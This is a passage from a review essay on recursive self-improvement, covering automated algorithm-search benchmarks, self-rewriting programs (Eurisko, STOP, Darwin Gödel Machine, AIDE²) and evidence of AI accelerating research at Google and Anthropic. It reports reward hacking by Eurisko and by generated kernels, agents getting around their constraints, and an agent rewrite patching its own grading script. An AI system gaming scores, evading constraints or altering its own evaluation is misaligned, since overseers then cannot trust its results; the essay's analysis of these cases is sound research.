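Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the changes in each submission, leaving out one system, Kimi K3. Some changes affect only how a run goes, such as its length, its settings or which saved version of the model to keep. Others affect how the model learns, by altering the loss, the update rule, the training data or the training signal. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only how the run goes and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns and averaged 0.226. Without Sokoban, the averages were 0.128 and 0.182.

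This comparison is correlational. Stronger systems altered the learning procedure more often, as the researchers point out, so they might have scored higher even without doing so. The choice of task could matter too. If agents mostly rewrote algorithms that were easy to beat, their submissions would score well even if tuning would have worked just as well. A better test would give the same system each task twice and, on one attempt, let it change only the settings.

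Comparing levels of reasoning effort is closer to an experiment, because the researchers set the level themselves. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Some of the increase in score came from having fewer failed attempts. At the lowest level, 6 of 30 attempts produced no usable model, compared with 1 of 60 at the highest. Without those attempts, the means are about 0.12 and 0.20. Only the GPT-5.6 systems offered the lowest level, but among them the score also rose with each increase in effort.

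The most successful submissions often changed the problem. Agents that solved every Sokoban puzzle replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled each step with the optimal move, and trained the model on the labels. One pruning submission added a round of training in which the pruned model learned from the original. On the averaging task, an agent built a tool that scored a combination of models in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare five methods.

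These are good engineering decisions, but they rely on known techniques, and some would not transfer to other problems. Labelling the optimal moves works for Sokoban because a program can find them, but it would not help with problems that nobody can yet solve. Chi and colleagues argue that training algorithms matter for recursive self-improvement because every later training run inherits a better one. Most of the largest gain in their benchmark did not come from such an algorithm.

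### Comparisons with tuning software and simple sampling

In Autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the code that trains a language model of about 50 million parameters and tests each version in a five-minute run. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that research agents would offer little beyond existing tuning software if they only adjusted numerical settings.

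*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared autoresearch with hyperparameter-tuning software. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. The tuning software could change only 14 settings, while the autoresearch agent could rewrite the code. Among the tuning methods, CMA-ES draws settings from a bell curve, which it keeps moving and reshaping towards the best results. TPE models which settings good trials have in common and tries more like them. The scores are prediction error in bits per byte of text, with the standard deviation between runs.

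| Method | Language model | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | none | 0.991 |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Agent editing the code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent editing the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
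| CMA-ES with a language model | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models do not beat the best classical methods on their own, and Chi and colleagues cite the comparison as a loss for autoresearch. But with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent's average was slightly better than CMA-ES's and practically tied with TPE's. More surprisingly, freedom to rewrite the code gave the agent no advantage over software that could change only 14 numbers. The code already used Muon and AdamW, so there may have been few quick improvements left to find in a five-minute run.

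The best method combined CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposed settings on every trial, and on 30% of trials the language model was given the proposal, the current state of CMA-ES and recent results, and could override the proposal. Even with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, this method reduced the error to 0.9766. Language models alone tracked past trials poorly. Two methods that used Qwen to choose settings ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search (56%), although they had access to every earlier failure.

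Elaborate evolutionary systems have also had trouble beating simple sampling. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each on nine mathematical problems. The first simple method, which requests independent programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six.

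How people set up the problem mattered more. On one problem, every method improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also seemed to help ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it. Some of the credit for AI discoveries may therefore belong to the people who wrote the prompt and chose the search space.

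Simple sampling does not always do as well as search. Si and colleagues compared their search with independent sampling on the pretraining task, using GPT-5 for both, and the search was clearly ahead after its second batch of 80 ideas. Training code can accumulate many small improvements, so learning from earlier attempts may help more there than in the mathematical problems.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs on mathematics and programming tasks to examine how such systems make progress. In one experiment on the mathematics tasks, they took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical constants with ordinary software, allowing 24 evaluations each. The tuned programs matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases, so the later part of those runs had gained little that ordinary tuning could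 not provide. The searches also wasted effort, since about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

### Tuning, recombination and design

Tuning was the most common kind of edit in Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, but structural changes were more likely to help. The odds that an edit improved the score were 1.55 times as high if it changed the program's architecture and 3.58 times as high if it added an outside software library, though the automatic labels were unreliable for the library category. If the second figure is right, using existing software is one of the most useful things a model can do.

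In Si and colleagues' searches, tuning ideas, which only changed settings, made up 4% to 9% of Claude Opus 4.5's proposals and 31% to 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Algorithmic ideas were riskier. On the pretraining task, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas had a much worse average loss than its tuning ideas (3.894 against 3.254), but the best of them had a lower loss than the best tuning idea (3.170 against 3.195). The greater variety of the algorithmic ideas probably helped, although GPT-5 also proposed more than five times as many of them.

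Most algorithmic changes seem to recombine published work. Xu and colleagues traced the origins of ASI-Evolve's attention designs and compared all of them with the 105 that beat DeltaNet.

| Origin of the design | Share of all designs | Share of the 105 successes | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | 51.7% | 48.6% | 5.6% |
| The system's earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% | 6.9% |
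| New | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.9% |

Only about seven of the new designs succeeded, so the success rate of new designs is uncertain. The new designs could also be more valuable than that rate suggests if later designs built on a few of them.

There are signs of more original work. Si and colleagues saw several proposals that closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models could not search the literature. Those papers were probably too recent for the models to have learned from, so the models may have arrived at the ideas independently. But human researchers could already come up with such ideas, and a proposal's resemblance to a paper does not show that the proposed method would work.

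The nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, is a more demanding comparison. By early 2026, the record had fallen from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut it to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level code. Two earlier AI systems had contributed 0.9% and 1.3%. *PACEvolve* (2026) reports a similar gain on an earlier version, from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds, partly from tuning settings and changing how much text the model processes at each stage. People had therefore achieved almost all of the 28-fold speedup, and Muon came out of the same competition.

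Changes in the mix over time are harder to judge because the studies classify changes differently. Chi and colleagues used newer models than Si and colleagues, yet fewer than half of the submissions they classified altered how a model learns. This is probably because the tasks differed. A request for ideas invites ambitious proposals, whereas an agent that must submit working code after four hours takes less risk by tuning. In AI4AI-Bench, more reasoning made agents more likely to change the learning algorithm, and stronger models have come out since August 2026, so design changes may now make up a larger share.

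For a feedback loop, where ideas come from may matter as much as how original they are. A search that mainly combines published work will slow down once it has tried the promising combinations, unless people keep publishing new work. ASI-Evolve's own experiments were a slightly more productive source of ideas than the literature. If that advantage grew, such a system could supply more of its own ideas, but each one would still need an experimental test.

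## Programs that rewrite their own search procedure

In nearly all of the searches described so far, people wrote the procedure that proposes and tests candidates, and it stayed the same however good the results were. A few programs were designed to improve that procedure as well, so they are direct tests of recursive self-improvement. The earliest well-known one dates from around 1980.

### Eurisko

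In 1976 Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to investigate next. AM rediscovered some familiar concepts, then stopped finding interesting ones. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it had reached. The heuristics Lenat had written suited the concepts AM started with.

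Its successor, Eurisko, which Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983), treated heuristics as another subject to explore. It stored them in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another, or even itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when using it led to good results. Eurisko favoured heuristics with high worth, so better heuristics could help it find still better ones.

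Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets under complicated rules. The journalist George Johnson reports that it easily won the 1981 tournament with principles it had discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". The inventor, Lenat, regularly went through the program's results and removed bad ideas, and he credited himself with about 60% of the win. Eurisko won again in 1982 under changed rules.

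One heuristic that Eurisko created soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that it made no discoveries itself but added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. This early case of reward hacking was possible because heuristics could change the records that determined their scores.

Lenat and Brown also explained why heuristics were much harder to discover than mathematical concepts. AM represented each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small edit often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took longer pieces of code, and the same kinds of edit almost always made them useless. To fix this, Lenat split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as its conditions and actions, so that changing one slot usually gave a sensible variant.

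However, people had to choose the slots, and a new field could need new ones. In an abstract reprinted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat describes finding a suitable representation as a serious part of the bottleneck. At the time, he was trying to get Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary of slots. In 1984 he moved on to Cyc, a project in which people wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand.

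Nobody seems to have compared Eurisko with a version whose heuristics stayed fixed, so it is hard to tell how much the self-modification contributed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich similarly called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, did credit Lenat with trying to explain AM's problems, which Haase considered unusual in AI research. The missing evidence about Eurisko is partly why Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson could later draw different lessons from it.

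### Schmidhuber's self-referential programs

In a 1987 thesis, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself. Programs at the lowest level solve tasks, and programs at each higher level modify those on the level directly below. Evidence becomes scarcer at each higher level, because scoring one modifier requires testing many of the programs it produces, and scoring a program that writes modifiers requires testing many modifiers.

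Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine, avoids noisy tests by requiring a proof. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The utility of continuing includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so it will not accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one. But the guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, and nobody can prove such statements about systems like a large neural network. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* points out that the practical successors of the Gödel machine test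 their rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements. A test can accept a useless or harmful change by luck.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, appeared in 2023. It starts with a short program, the improver, that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. The score of an improver I is the average result it achieves on a set of tasks:

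score(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s))

Here s is the starting code for a task and u is that task's scoring function. STOP then has the improver improve its own code, with this average as the score. The result becomes the next improver, which repeats the step.

The language model's weights never changed, but the outcome depended on which model was used. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from one iteration to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The same recursive procedure can therefore make an improver better or worse, depending on the quality of the model's proposals.

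### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP rewrites a small program built around a language model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes later systems that made more of the agent editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced in 2025, lets a coding agent rewrite its whole codebase. It keeps an archive of agents and favors parents with high scores and few descendants, so that it also explores neglected branches. Each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

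Sakana AI reports that the best agent gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, more than doubling the starting score. The system also outperformed a version in which the agent making the edits stayed fixed.

The design makes the plausible assumption that an agent better at fixing software is also better at improving agents, since both tasks involve editing code. However, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites evidence that an agent's own score can diverge from its descendants' performance. It also describes a successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks used for evolution but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out collections. Sakana AI lists related failures from its own projects, including changes that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment and agents that find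 ways around their constraints.

### AIDE²

AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026, applies the idea to agents that do AI research. Its inner loop is a research agent that receives some code and a measure to improve, and tries changes until it has spent a fixed amount of money. Its outer loop is another agent, which rewrites the research agent:

1. The outer agent reads earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one.
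2. The new version works on a set of tasks in machine learning, combinatorial programming and the design of agent harnesses.
3. An evaluator scores its solutions on data that it never saw. The average is its grade.
4. If the grade is the highest so far, the new version becomes the one that the next round edits.

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites, of which the evaluator accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the evaluator accepted two and four rewrites.

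The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues calculate what would happen if no proposal were any better than the original and grades differed only through independent noise. The first proposal would then beat the original half the time, the second would be the best of three a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of acceptances in 99 proposals is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

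The three AIDE² runs accepted an average of 4.3. The size of the improvement is more informative, since the noise would have to have a standard deviation of about 0.03 to produce a rise of 0.075 in this way. The best evidence comes from four benchmarks not used for selection. Higher is better in every row.

| Held-out benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
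|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research codebases (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather model (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one. It did far better than the human-engineered agent on programming contests and probably better on weather, although the human-engineered agent's weather results varied a great deal. The two effectively tied on research codebases, and the final agent's lead in machine-learning competitions was about the size of the measurement error.

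### The rewrites

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and favoured those that had worked while still trying the others. It also replaced the history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for experiments.

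These are sensible changes, but they use known techniques, and Weco AI had deliberately simplified the starting agent. Some of the starting agent's runs ended early because the prompt outgrew the language model's context window. Part of the improvement therefore came from fixing an obvious weakness, and there may not be another as large for later rewrites to fix. One added rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice in the held-out runs.

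The language models' weights never changed. Every graded agent used Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7. The new harness could make up for a weaker model on some tasks. With a larger budget on the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash with the final harness scored 1858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original harness scored 1796. But on machine-learning competitions the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results, so its benefit may shrink as models improve.

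The researchers also checked for reward hacking on kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. They timed each kernel alone and then inside a real training program. They counted it as a hack if it appeared more than 2% faster alone but crashed in training or lost over half its speedup there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. The final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is only about three of the 38 test cases. The fall from 55% is larger, and it is encouraging because the grade did not measure this behaviour. The final agent also contained a patch for one task's held-out scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The patch fixed a real flaw, but it means a rewrite could affect the grading.

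### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

In the main run, the human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite. The research agent improved but never took over improving itself, so the run shows a fixed AI system improving another research agent of the same general design.

Weco AI tested the missing step separately, in what it calls an ignition test. It used the agent discovered at step 47 as the outer agent in three 50-step runs, and the human-engineered agent in three more. All six runs started by editing the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The discovered agent's runs levelled off after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-engineered agent's, but Weco AI called the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. This caution is to its credit, because the company sells research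 agents and had a commercial reason to present the result more favourably.

The test is noisy because an inner agent can have a lucky search and its solution can get a lucky score. If the outer loop then accepts a bad rewrite, every later proposal builds on it. Suppose final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and one improver is truly better by 0.01. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 16 runs with each improver. At the speed of the main run, 32 runs of 50 steps would take about 128 days one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but not money, most of which is spent on grading candidates.

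More runs might not reveal a difference between the improvers, because the tasks may leave little room above 0.78 for a harness around this language model. The main run ended at 0.778, almost the same as both averages in the ignition test. If so, even a much better improver would finish near 0.78. Testing the improvers on a weaker starting agent would leave more room for a difference. Using the original research agent as an outer agent would also help, because that comparison would measure how much the run had improved the agent's ability to improve agents.

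### Measuring a better improver

The ignition test is an example of what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same start with equal budgets. A full version also evaluates the results on tasks that neither used. The gain from the better improver is

g(s, I₁, B) − g(s, I₀, B)

where g is the expected held-out improvement when an improver I₀ or I₁ spends budget B on the starting system s.

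Watching a single run cannot replace this test, because the system and its improver change together. Suppose any improver can raise one system's score by 0.1 and another's by 0.8. If an early improver worked on the first system and a later one worked on the second, their gains would differ by 0.7 even though the improvers are equally good. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because the easy improvements have already been made.

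A fixed-improver control runs the whole loop twice, once allowing the improver to be revised and once keeping the original throughout. Comparing the runs shows whether revising the improver improves results over a run, but it doesn't isolate the improver's skill, because the two runs soon have different systems to work on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a frozen-knowledge control, which keeps the same improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs, to test whether that knowledge was useful.

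To show acceleration, an experiment has to measure the gain per unit of resources over several generations, including the resources spent on improving the improver. If improvements become twice as hard to find with each generation, the improver has to become twice as productive each generation to keep the gain constant.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, released by mid-October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. One of the four is STOP, another involves a system that learns drawing skills, and the other two also train a model's weights. Only 22% of the 90 studies repeated the full loop and evaluated at least two of the runs on tasks not used in development.

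### Systems that train their own weights

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, used one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to carry out research tasks, judge the results, and write workflows, which are instructions for dividing a task among several copies of the model. The researchers then trained the model on transcripts of its own best work and repeated the cycle without changing the training procedure.

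In the swap test, the original model carried out workflows written by itself and by the once-trained model. Outside judges preferred the results from the trained model's workflows in 64% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the trained model was a better improver, because the same model did the work in both cases. But most of the 12 tasks had also been candidates for training, so the model may have learned about those tasks in particular. The judges were language models, and one of them had generated the tasks. On two software benchmarks scored by running code, two cycles of training brought no improvement.

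Other attempts at weight training have had trouble improving results on outside measures. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which automated the later training of a model with 30 billion parameters. Its development score reached record highs, but its performance on the external target did not improve. In ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings, average gains on outside benchmarks fell from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 and then 0.38.

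*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an adequate test. It describes a system that can generate training data for a model, edit the model's harness or train its weights. A scheduler decides what to do next, and another component revises the scheduler's instructions after each fixed-budget round. In a swap test on the same system, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, or 47% more.

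The researchers also ran five rounds with and without these revisions. The total gain was 26.2 points with them and 20.7 without, and the lead grew every round. Gains per round fell in both cases, but more slowly with the revisions. They dropped to 1.5 points or less in the fourth round with the original improver and in the fifth with revisions.

A comparison of the original and revised improvers should also count the budget used for revisions, which Tan and colleagues recorded separately from the budget for each round. If a revision used more than 47% of a round's budget, the original improver would have gained more per unit of budget in the swap test, although one revision can help in several later rounds.

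Part of the decline may come from the benchmarks, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100%. The model began at 71.2% on one set of science questions, so it could gain at most 28.8 points. A test for acceleration needs a measure without this limit, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed result, which can keep halving.

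## What AI laboratories and outside evaluators observe

The programs that rewrite themselves were small systems working on benchmarks. AI companies can observe more directly whether AI helps them build the next frontier model sooner. Some now say it does, but they mostly mean help with coding and experiments, which is much broader than algorithm search. The clearest published gains from algorithm search come from Google.

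### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, and a kernel splits each multiplication into smaller ones. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models evolve programs, searched for better ways to split them. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the improved method made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. If it took up a fraction f, running it 1.23 times as fast saves

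f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19f

which equals 1% when f is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had used the rule for more than a year when it reported the result. The recovered capacity is a lot of hardware, but it supports all of Google's services, so AI research presumably gets only part of the benefit.

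In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing Google's TPU chips, and that one of its circuit designs went into the next generation. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier 1% reduction in training time has grown.

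### Putting the 1% in proportion

Suppose that software efficiency triples each year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. A 1% cut in training time is then worth

−ln(0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 0.0091

or just under 1% of a year's progress on a logarithmic scale. That is a little more than three days. To supply another tripling each year, searches would have to find about 109 separate gains of this size, or roughly two a week.

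But there is no reason to treat this early result as a ceiling. It came from a single kernel and from language models that are now well out of date. Gains in different parts of training multiply, so 50 gains of this size would cut training time by about 39%. Klarna's result suggests that code with less expert tuning leaves more room for improvement. The kernel's 5% limit also doesn't apply to a search for better training data or a better learning rule, although the results of such a search are much harder to test than a kernel's speed.

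AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and its kernel improvement cut their training time by 1%. This is recursive in a weak sense, but such a small saving does little to speed up the next search.

### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic's "When AI builds itself", published in June 2026, reports several measures of how AI helps the company's staff, ranging from something very like algorithm search to general impressions of productivity.

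| Measure | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times faster with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Skill at search with a fixed goal |
| Agents working on an open problem in AI safety | Closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two people | Ability to design experiments once people have set the problem and the score |
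| Choosing the next step in 129 research sessions | Beat the person's choice 51% of the time (November 2025), then 64% (April 2026) | Improving judgement, in cases where the person had taken a detour |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Volume of code, whatever its value |
| Poll of 130 research staff | Median estimate of about 4 times as much output | How much help people think they get |

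In the first test, Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, while a fixed set of checks guards against errors. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude's improvement from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in less than a year is good evidence that language models have become much better at proposing changes to training code. We can infer little from it about how much faster Anthropic trains its own large models. A 52-fold gain in frontier training would equal about 3.6 years of progress at a rate of tripling each year, but engineers have already found the easy speedups in frontier code.

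Of the projects described here, the safety project most resembles a search for new training methods. Its agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Many earlier searches had the same problem with results found on proxy tasks.

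The other measures concern broader help. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that the rise still implies researchers have more than doubled their output. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

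Staff polls are weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave the company's staff survey little weight because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Direct experiments have problems too. In METR's trial in early 2025, AI tools made developers take 19% longer on their tasks (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026, but calls its newer data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. One difficulty is that METR cannot reliably measure how long a developer spends on a task while running several agents at once.

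### METR's assessment

METR then studied the pace of model improvement itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March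 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR is much less sure of the 80% figure, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

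METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If so, most of the acceleration probably comes from people getting more done with AI rather than from autonomous searches that discover better training methods. Still, many small discoveries could add up even if none is highly significant.

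Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes METR's view of algorithmic progress, which would help most in separating the effects of automated search from those of other factors. METR did publish descriptions of the evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind is missing.

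### Other explanations for the faster trend

There are less dramatic ways to interpret the public data. The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

After the assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation for the speedup in Anthropic's models, in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

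This serious objection would also help to explain the figure of 1.4, because the earlier period for all developers already includes OpenAI's faster progress. It doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, since both causes could have operated at once, and METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not seen. But we can't separate the two causes using the benchmark trend alone.

The release of a much larger model could also make the trend look steeper. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone are consistent with a jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased internal models are not. So some of the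 acceleration is probably real, even if it is smaller than twofold.

### What the companies have announced

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs.

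In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold.

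On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amendment to the S-1 filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, since expected progress counts, but the announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence about what has already happened.

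Google DeepMind has made a broader claim with less data. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), this means that AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug later models. Designing architectures and tuning settings could well include algorithm search, but debugging does not, and generating data usually does not. AI agents also control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

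Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. This pace is consistent with Kavukcuoglu's account, but it is a poor measure of research progress because a company can release several versions of much the same work. Kavukcuoglu is well placed to know what caused the gains, but he has an interest in presenting his company as a leader in this area.

### How much of the acceleration comes from search

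The 1% gain at Google is the only production gain in frontier training that outsiders can both trace to algorithm search and quantify. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from search. The share could be well above zero, since Claude is plainly good at optimizing code and Anthropic has every reason to use it for that. But METR's 80% figure covers all help from AI, including writing ordinary software and running experiments that people thought of, so it doesn't measure the contribution of search alone.

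The categories overlap in daily work. An engineer who has Claude test 30 versions of a kernel overnight is running an algorithm search, while the same engineer asking Claude to fix a crash is getting ordinary coding help. The company counts both as code that Claude wrote.

To settle the question, a company would need to record which changes to its training method came from automated search, then train models with and without those changes. Suppose a new method is four times as efficient as last year's, but only 3.6 times as efficient without the changes that search found. Search's share of the gain is then

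ln(4/3.6) / ln(4) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. Because gains overlap, the company should also add the same changes to last year's method and see how much they help there. It would need to repeat the comparison at more than one model size, and report the compute it spent on searches, including the ones that failed.

Measuring AI's broader help would need a different test, because the finished method doesn't show whether AI let people try their own ideas sooner. A company could randomly assign some research projects to use older models and compare how long these and the other projects take to reach the same result. Researchers might resist this, and projects differ so much that the company would need to include many of them.

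None of this requires a company to publish its methods. An outside evaluator could check the records and release only the final shares, much as METR released its 80% estimate without the evidence behind it. The companies have some reason to agree to such a check. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that in December 2025 OpenAI said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

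## Economic models of the feedback loop

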